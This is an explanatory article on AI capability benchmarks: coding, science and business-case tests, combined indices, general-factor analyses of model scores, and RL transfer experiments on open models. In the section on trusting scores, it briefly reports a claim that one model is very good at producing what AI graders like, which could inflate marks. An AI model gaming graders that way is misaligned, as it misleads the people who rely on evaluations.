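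In AA-3D, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, models build interactive three-dimensional scenes and people rate the results. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 1,318 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,271. If the ratings follow the Elo formula used in chess, a 47-point lead means people would prefer Astra's scene to Fable's about 57% of the time.

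Some general models can also control robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. On Artificial Analysis's robotics test, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75. Artificial Analysis is adding harder tasks because the best models can now do most of the basic ones. Gato also handled text, images and a robot arm with one set of weights, but it could not have written the robot's software.

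Single models cover video and sound less well. The top model on Artificial Analysis' main index cannot take in a recording directly, because the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists text and images as the model's inputs and text as its only output.

### Programming

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, about 21 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierSWE v2, another programming test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.2%. Three and a half years earlier, GPT-4 had ranked in the bottom 5% on a competitive programming site.

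In a larger experiment, an engineer at Anthropic asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. Anthropic says the result starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and login screen. The project is far bigger than any benchmark task, but it is a single success that Anthropic chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed at such projects.

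Newer models do not always program better. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents, even though it gained five points on the company's general index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers on one component test.

### Natural science

The science-workflow test in OpenAI's comparison appears to be Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, in which a model uses a computer terminal to attempt 70 research tasks from five domains. Claude Mythos 5.2 has since scored 74.6% on that test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

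With only 70 tasks, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, assuming the tasks are a random sample of scientific computing. The jump from 22.4% to 64.6% is far too large to be luck, but Gemini 4 Carbon's 64.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 68.1% in Anthropic's comparison are too close to rank the two models with confidence.

Besides test results, Anthropic reports that in trials before release, the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Mythos 5.2 also predicted the structure of capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies into cells, and was accurate for 28 of the 34 it attempted. The capsid work is the easiest to assess because Anthropic reported the failures as well as the successes. All of these results are the developer's own accounts.

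### Business analysis

Business schools teach with case studies, in which students read about a company's situation and decide what it should do. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, turned 238 of these cases into a benchmark of 615 questions in 18 disciplines. For one question, the model must value a luxury carmaker at its stock-market launch. For another, it must advise a hospital's chief medical officer on promoting an excellent doctor who works badly with colleagues.

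For each question, the researchers turned the instructor's solution into a checklist of equally weighted points. A model read the whole case and wrote an answer, and a second model marked it against the checklist. On a subset of questions, three trained annotators wrote their own checklists and marked the answers without seeing the automatic scores, to test whether human and automatic marking agreed in direction.

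Patel and colleagues gave the full benchmark to four OpenAI models spanning about two years. Partial credit is the share of points that an answer covers, while a complete answer has to cover every one:

| Model | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |

(The 46.5% follows from the 1.1-point gain that the researchers report between the last two models.)

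Partial credit rose by more than ten points in all twelve disciplines with at least 15 questions, and by almost 32 in economics. Improvement has since slowed. GPT-5.4 scored only 2.3 points higher than GPT-5, and Claude Fable 5, a much larger model than earlier public ones, scored 88.0%, against 88.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The gap between 87% and 48% arises partly because a complete answer must include every point on its checklist. The checklists contain 8,369 points, or nearly 14 per question. If GPT-5.4 missed each point independently with a probability of 12.8%, only about 15% of its answers would be complete. The actual share is three times as high, so the misses must be concentrated in certain questions. Many instructors would give a good mark to an answer that missed one point of 14, but the 48% figure is the relevant one for work in which any omission is a serious problem.

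The human standard here is the instructor's model answer, not the work of students or managers under the same conditions. Patel and colleagues also note that answers lose no marks for false statements about matters the checklists don't cover, so an answer could get full marks and still mislead a client.

### What a combined index covers

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, which people often use to compare general models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives these weights for version 5.0:

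| Test | What a model has to do | Weight | Private questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Complete office projects and produce files | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in online business software | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete tasks by typing commands | 10% | No |
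| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do the same for scientific research | 15% | No |
| CritPt (hard subset) | Solve physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without guessing | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer hard knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% | No |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra follows with 62. Each model can do every kind of work in the table to some degree.

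The index covers a narrower range of work than its nine tests suggest. Changing code and typing commands at a terminal account for 40% of the total score. The index mainly uses English text, and Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately. No part of the index tests creative writing. The total score can also hide weak areas. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index when it appeared and had the best score on four of the nine tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). But it was weaker than Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and behind three lower-ranked models on knowledge work.

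### How far to trust the scores

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions. Private questions reduce that risk, and they make up 60% of the Intelligence Index by weight. Patel and colleagues found no copies of their cases in common public collections of training text, but they could not inspect the data that AI companies use. In their tests, models scored 85.9% on finance questions about real companies and only 70.9% on those about fictional ones. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the real companies' accounts. Memorised answers cannot explain the Riemann proof, however, since no accepted proof existed.

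Many of the scores come from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and reported that Astra led by 5.5 points. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the test's leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. OpenAI also ran the models at different effort settings, with the higher setting for Fable. These differences could matter to a lead as small as 5.5 points, though they don't make the result false. Because of the fallback, a score under Fable's name may also include work by a second network.

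A model's score can depend more on its harness than on the model itself. The harness is the software that passes information to the model, manages its notes and runs its tools. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to its developer's own features and 70.3% with the standard one. That gap of almost 30 points is larger than three of the four gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Comparisons between generations are therefore much more reliable when an outside tester uses the same harness for every model.

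Models that do well on an exam may not do well at the job. Patel and colleagues write that high marks on the US medical licensing exam led many people to conclude that models could reason like doctors, although its multiple-choice questions don't represent real patients well. Newer tests are closer to real work, and Artificial Analysis has retired several exam-style ones from its index. But even a business case provides most of the relevant facts in one document and requires a single written answer. A consultant has to find the facts, ask follow-up questions and live with the consequences of the advice. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

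Models are easiest to train in the fields that have good tests, and this is the hardest problem to correct for. If a program can check an answer, a developer can use the same kind of check as the score in reinforcement learning. Mathematics and programming have both advantages, which fiction and teaching lack. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how evenly progress has spread. The business results are some evidence against this, because the share of complete answers rose by 36 points on non-numerical questions and by 30 on numerical ones. However, a model marked those answers, and according to the *thezvi* newsletter, GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what AI graders like. If so, higher marks in subjects without an answer key may partly reflect that skill.

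## Do abilities rise together? The general factor in model scores

GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four kinds of task, but two models are too few to show whether models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others. Finding out requires scores from many models on many tests.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, so people who did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that high scores on one test do not tend to go with high or low scores on the other. Spearman suggested that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explained this pattern, which is called the positive manifold.

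*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the usual figures for people. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. The pattern appears in groups of low ability as well as high, so finding a general factor in a group does not show that its members have high ability.

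### How to extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses the columns into a few numbers per model:

1. Put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so *K* tests have a total variance of *K*.
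2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Choose a weight for each test, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and calculate each model's weighted sum of scores. The best weights are those that make the sums differ as much as possible between models. This sum is the first principal component.
4. Divide the variance of the sum by *K* to get the first component's share of all the variation.
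5. Look for another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

When all the correlations are positive, all the weights in the first component are positive too, so the component is a kind of overall score. Researchers treat it as the general factor.

The share is easy to calculate if every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*. No test deserves more weight than another, so each weight is 1/√*K*. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*, and the first component's share is

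(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

For four tests, a correlation of 0.90 between every pair gives a share of 3.7/4, or about 92%, a correlation of 0.73 gives about 80%, and no correlation gives 25%. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the share is at least as large as the formula gives for their average.

The formula also shows that the first component's share is larger when there are fewer tests. With an average correlation of 0.50, it accounts for 62.5% of the variation in four tests, 54% in 12 and 51% in 40. The human figure of 40 to 50% usually comes from a longer list of tests, so comparing it with a result from five AI benchmarks exaggerates the difference.

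Many of the studies use factor analysis, which is closely related to PCA. It separates out the variation specific to each test, including measurement error, and identifies dimensions only in the variation the tests share. It therefore tends to explain a lower percentage of the variance than PCA does on the same scores.

### What researchers have found in model scores

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study, analysed the scores of 29 models from the time of GPT-3 on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors, rather than one, described the scores best: comprehension (33% of the variation), predicting the next piece of text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which suggests that a change to a model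 can improve one ability and damage another.

The sample was small for so many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common measure of fit that should be at least 0.95. The three factors also correlated positively with one another, so the result is compatible with a general factor underlying all three.

Ilić and Gignac used far more models, starting with 3,862 from a public collection and removing near-duplicates until 591 remained. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge was 0.73, much higher than in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. But a statistical model with only that factor did not fit well, so they had to add a smaller factor for reading and knowledge.

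Part of the difference from people may come from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, far more than a person could answer without getting tired, and longer tests give more consistent scores, which correlate more strongly with each other. But when Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63. The tests also left out spatial ability, and most of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU.

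Newer benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (These figures match Epoch's summary, but its description of the analysis swaps them.) A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

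Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used PCA on model scores from benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variation and had positive weights for all the main benchmarks. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. It had positive weights for tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights for some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

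Epoch's explanation is that Anthropic put more effort into coding and computer use than into mathematics. The second component has to be uncorrelated with an overall score, so it almost inevitably gives some tests positive weights and others negative ones. It shows only where Claude models did better or worse than their overall level would suggest, so the negative weights do not mean that Claude was bad at mathematics. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than they are.

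*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a larger analysis, of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Every benchmark had a correlation of more than 0.76 with that factor, so the factor explained more than half of the variation in each.

The same researchers also gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid. Scores on the picture version correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, the result raises the possibility that popular benchmarks agree with one another partly because they test similar things.

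### Release dates, model size and shared text

Scores could rise together because newer models are better at everything. Epoch AI warns that if a benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, almost any other benchmark with the same range will rank them similarly. Rankings can differ more when benchmarks cover only recent models.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each test's scores. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each test's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from that line. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten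 correlations between pairs of tests stayed positive.

So a substantial general factor remains among models after this adjustment. The adjustment is rough, because progress on a benchmark slows as scores approach 100%, and a straight line can't capture that slowdown. The 77% may therefore still include some of the shared trend.

Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in model scores largely reflects the scale of the models. The factor disappeared when Kearns built a statistical model in which scale influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. This statistical model also predicted performance on new benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, however, the number of weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the general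 factor, so it accounts for only about 29% of the differences between models on that factor. The number of weights is an incomplete measure of scale, since it leaves out how much data a model has learned from.

If larger models are better at most things, their abilities do rise together, whatever the reason. Kearns's result mainly weakens the idea that the factor is a mental faculty like the one Spearman imagined. It would also be a problem for anyone using the factor to compare two models of the same size.

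Shared training data can also strengthen the pattern. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more from them will probably do better in law, history and medicine at once. Many publicly available models are also modified copies of others, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people. Ilić and Gignac removed obvious copies but could not remove all similarity due to shared origins.

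Saturation has the opposite effect: the general factor can seem to weaken because the tests have become too easy. Once the best models all score around 90% on a test, the remaining differences between them come increasingly from faulty questions and luck, so their scores on it correlate less with their scores on other tests.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and has declined since. The evidence comes from four tests (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) and a separate PCA for each period:

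| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first followed the same approach, building larger networks and training them on more text, so their models differed mainly in scale. Later they began to specialise, for example in code or long chains of reasoning, and their models' strengths diverged.

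This is plausible, but the last row is very weak evidence. With only four models, the first component of even four unrelated tests would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the significance test used for the other periods can't be run with so few models, and calls the result descriptive.

Another sign of a new dimension is also weaker than it looks. Krakauer reports a variance of 1.88 for the second component in the last period, and treats anything above 1 as a possible separate factor. But four standardised tests have a total variance of 4, so if the first component takes 64% of it, the second can have at most 1.44. Krakauer's figure uses a scale that inflates variances in small samples, and on the usual scale the value is about 1.41.

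The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond and used seven models in each period, the share fell further, from 92% to 77%. However, a single correlation of 0.73 among seven models has a margin of error from about zero to 0.96. Averaging several correlations reduces this uncertainty only a little, because they all come from the same seven models.

Release dates could help explain the decline, although Krakauer rules them out because models within a six-month period are nearly the same age. Only the later period was that short, and the earlier one lasted about 13 months. Scores on MATH were rising by 34 percentage points a year, so a longer period would include more shared improvement and produce higher correlations. Saturation could also have lowered the later figure.

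In a cumulative analysis of the same four tests, Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release. The first component always explained at least 90% of the variance, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Krakauer reasonably argues that the large gap between early and late models hides the recent divergence. The size of the general factor therefore depends heavily on which models a researcher analyzes together.

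The choice of tests matters as much. Krakauer's first component accounts for 93% of the variation in scores on four tests, 90% on five and 62% on six, although the number of models with complete scores also falls, from 22 to 19 to nine.

Two of Krakauer's other arguments for specialisation are unconvincing. One is that adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, to the five-test analysis turns the first component by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer calls the most consequential result. But a complete change of direction would be 90 degrees, so the weights on the five tests hardly change, and the shift comes from a single model.

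Krakauer also removes the first component from the scores, finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, and concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. Arithmetic alone would produce the negative correlations. If an overall score gives five tests nearly equal weight, whatever remains after its removal must add up to about zero for each model. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on others, and the average correlation must be close to −0.25, which matches the −0.24 Krakauer found. Individual pairs can still be informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond stay positively correlated, as do GSM8K and HumanEval.

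### A weaker factor can go with broader models

Even if the general factor has weakened, models may have become more general. A general factor describes how models differ from one another. It does not measure how many things any of them can do, as a made-up example shows:

| Model | Law | Mathematics | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
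| Early C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Later D | 95 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Later E | 85 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Later F | 85 | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Later G | 85 | 85 | 85 | 95 |

Among the early models, every correlation between fields is 1, and the first component accounts for all of the variation. Among the later ones, every correlation is −1/3, and the first component accounts for 33% of the variation, the lowest share possible with four models. Yet every later model scores higher than every early one in all four fields. If covering a field means scoring at least 80 in it, coverage rose from no fields to all four while the general factor disappeared.

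Analyzing all seven models together raises the first component's share to 99%, because the gap between early and later models is much larger than the differences among the later ones. Krakauer's separate and cumulative results could differ for the same reason.

A group of models could also be bad at most tasks and still have a strong general factor, as long as the better models are slightly better at everything. A rising general factor would therefore not prove that models are becoming broader.

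Spearman's law of diminishing returns is the idea in psychology that *g* matters less among the ablest people. If it also held for AI, the general factor would be weaker among better models. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, looked for this pattern in two groups of programs, the entries in a 2015 competition for playing unfamiliar video games and some simple programs in an artificial environment. Neither group showed it, but the results did not clearly support the reverse pattern either.

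Those programs have little in common with current language models, so the study does not settle whether Krakauer is right. It does show that the general factor need not be weaker among better systems. Tests of this law can also mislead, because selecting only the best performers narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower correlations even if nothing else has changed. Comparing only the frontier models of a single year has the same effect.

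Researchers can avoid this dependence on the group by measuring each system alone. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose separate measures of capability and generality, like those Dhar and colleagues use. A system's scores then stay the same when other systems join or leave the comparison, unless this changes how difficulty is measured.

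### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmark scores are so strongly correlated, Epoch condenses them into one number for each model. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks and can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. This is useful because benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and developers rarely test new models on old benchmarks.

The method comes from item response theory, which Epoch AI describes as a way to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is an S-shaped curve:

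score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software then estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, a hard test has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy test, which implies a capability of 2, and 12% on the hard one, so the hard test must have a difficulty of 4. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is 4. Because Model B took both tests, A and C can be placed on the same scale.

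The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A 10-point rise does not correspond to a fixed gain in accuracy or a fixed number of new skills.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that estimated capabilities rose in a roughly straight line over time. The calculation did not use release dates, so it did not force this trend. A rising index is therefore good evidence that newer models do better across the available benchmarks, including those that were too hard for older models. Gains in only one field do not easily raise the index, and Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores.

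The index is much weaker evidence that breadth is increasing. It assumes that each model has a single capability, so it cannot show whether models have several. A large mismatch between predicted and actual scores would count against this assumption, and Epoch says that the match is very good. But two models with different strengths can still have the same index, and large gains in coding and mathematics can raise the index while other abilities stay the same. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which would be unnecessary if the general index captured every difference between models. Work that no benchmark covers has no effect on the index.

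### Four scales, with people included

A single scale fits even less well when it includes people. On GPQA Diamond, experts in the relevant science score about 81%, and highly educated people from other fields score 22%, slightly below what they would get by guessing. The best models score about 95%. On abstract picture puzzles, ordinary people do very well and many models do badly. No single measure of ability can put people above models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

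In September 2026 researchers outside Epoch published a version of the index with four scales instead of one. Each model has four abilities, and each benchmark depends on them to different degrees. The researchers treated nine groups of people as additional test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. They named each scale after the tests that depended on it most:

| Scale | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
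|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Above all nine groups |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract picture puzzles, including ARC-AGI | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks on a computer | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Legacy question-answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unclear, because recent models have not taken them |

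The four-scale version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. This is good evidence that one number leaves out something important, at least when the comparison includes people and older tests.

The position of people on each scale is much less certain. The average test-taker had only about six scores, and the full table of models and benchmarks was 94% empty. At first, different runs of the calculation produced different scales. To stabilize them, the researchers required experts to be at least as good as skilled non-specialists on every scale, and nudged each new model above its predecessor. These assumptions are sensible, but they build some shared improvement into the results, so the four scales are not independent evidence that abilities rise together. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs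 the best models were below the average adult on fluid intelligence.

The models' lead in science also needs careful interpretation. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%. A chemist usually knows one part of chemistry very well, but these tests reward some knowledge of every part. Every model since 2023 scored above all the human groups on this scale, including models that people would not have trusted to run a laboratory.

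A single scale works fairly well for ranking language models against one another, because developers build them in similar ways from similar data. People acquire their abilities differently, and tests that people find hard are often easy for models. A model that outscores most others on nearly every benchmark can therefore still score below an ordinary adult on some of them.

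## Why one network is good at many things: transfer or coverage

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI describes two kinds of world in which this could happen. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities that each take completely different work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models with many skills.

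AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, could only play Go, while early language models such as GPT-2 learned many tasks just from predicting web text.

### Why benchmark scores hardly separate the two

Suppose a company's new model scores ten points higher than its old one in both law and chemistry. The company may have improved a general ability that both subjects use, or it may have bought training data for each. The published scores would look the same. In both cases, law and chemistry scores would also be correlated across companies, since companies with more money can buy more data for every subject.

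If the company bought only the legal data, the model's chemistry score would also rise in a deep world but not in a contingent one. Outsiders can't run that experiment on a commercial model, so they have to look for indirect evidence.

Epoch sees a sign of a contingent world in the "Claudiness" dimension, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, because much of that data would be unnecessary in a deep world. But Epoch points out that developers could be buying this data and still getting excellent transfer from it.

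Epoch also suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared them for. If the scores still followed general capability, separate preparation for each task could not explain the pattern. But outsiders can't tell what counts as unusual without knowing the training data.

Most real cases probably fall between pure transfer and pure coverage, so it is more useful to ask how much training in one subject improves performance in another. Researchers can measure this on open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further.

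### Training on one subject and testing on others

The basic experiment is simple. Researchers take an open model, train it with reinforcement learning on problems from one subject, and test it on several. Most of them use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program gives each answer a score *R*, and the method calculates each answer's advantage over the rest of the group:

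*A* = (*R* − average of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Each copy trained on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what code does without running it). The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they had trained on them directly. The pattern was much the same for both sizes. In mathematics and programming, training on other subjects helped mostly on easier tests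 and much less on competition problems.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar imbalance in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Each row of this table shows a copy trained on 5,000 problems from one subject, and each column shows its gain on a test, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
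| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics raised logic scores by only 9 points, compared with 77 from training on logic.

The higher science scores are weak evidence that the model got better at science, because it may only have learned to finish its answers in the right format. The test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. The copies trained on mathematics or logic scored about 20%, which is still worse than guessing.

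Format also complicates the results of *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), in which Li, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights on mathematics, programming or puzzles. They used both a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an "instruct" version already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training on ordinary mathematics problems raised the base model's average on two puzzle tests from 9% to 24%. On one of these, a set of logic-grid puzzles, its score rose from 0.3% to 21%. But training on programming raised the same score to 31%, and the instruct version scored 31.5% before any of this training. Much of the improvement was therefore probably in following instructions. The other test, in which the solver works out who is lying, is better evidence of transfer, because training on mathematics raised even the instruct version's score from 10% to 25%.

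Li and colleagues also conclude that mathematics training harms programming, but a change in how the model laid out its answers is a more likely cause of the lower scores. The base model's average on two programming tests fell from 67% to 61% after training on ordinary mathematics problems, and to 30% after training on an arithmetic game. The ordinary problems raised one test score from 70% to 82% and lowered the other from 65% to 39%. Both tests ask for short programs, so a real loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores. Li and colleagues found a similar layout problem after programming training, which made the base model's answers to other tasks harder for the marking software to read.

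*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model on mathematics also improved its programming. The starting model had only 1.5 billion weights, but it had already learned from a much larger model to write out long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues trained copies on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics or programming made the model worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between subjects that need similar reasoning, but can vanish when the reasoning differs.

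One of their results does not fit that conclusion well. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the structured kind. But this copy got worse at the loosely structured tests, so better loosely structured reasoning is unlikely to explain its gain in mathematics. A simpler explanation is that almost any practice improves these models' mathematics, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

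Hu and colleagues also tested 18 existing open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, comparing each with the version from before its reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others, but results varied widely. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they had trained on. In other subjects, three lost more than 20 points and one gained 24.

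### How far the gains reach

Researchers can also measure how similar the test problems are to the training problems. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 problems that were similar in meaning, then tested them on five sets of problems that were progressively less similar to the training problems. The 7-billion-weight model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The 3-billion-weight model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each set had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and could be chance. The steady decline in both models is stronger evidence that the training helped less as the problems became less similar.

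A conventional test would not reveal this decline. When Chen and colleagues trained the larger model on a mathematics benchmark's practice problems, it scored 74.04% on the separate test problems. A copy trained on the test problems themselves scored 74.00%. New questions of a familiar type were evidently no harder for the model than questions it had trained on, so a good score on them is weak evidence of transfer to other subjects.

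Some training helps with quite different tasks. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 100 games, played one move at a time and displayed as grids of text symbols. Its accuracy on a separate collection of reasoning problems rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. A copy trained on mathematics reached 62.3%, and one trained on programming reached 59.0%. The advantage of games over mathematics was small (95% interval: 0.4 to 2.0 points), and the effects of game training on competition mathematics and real software repairs were inconclusive.

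### Drawing out what pretraining supplied

Most researchers explain this pattern by saying that reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities the model already has from pretraining. Practice in any subject may teach a model to work step by step and to finish its answer properly. Those habits help wherever pretraining supplied the relevant knowledge, which would explain why mathematics improves after almost any kind of training. They help little with puzzles of a kind the model has hardly ever seen.

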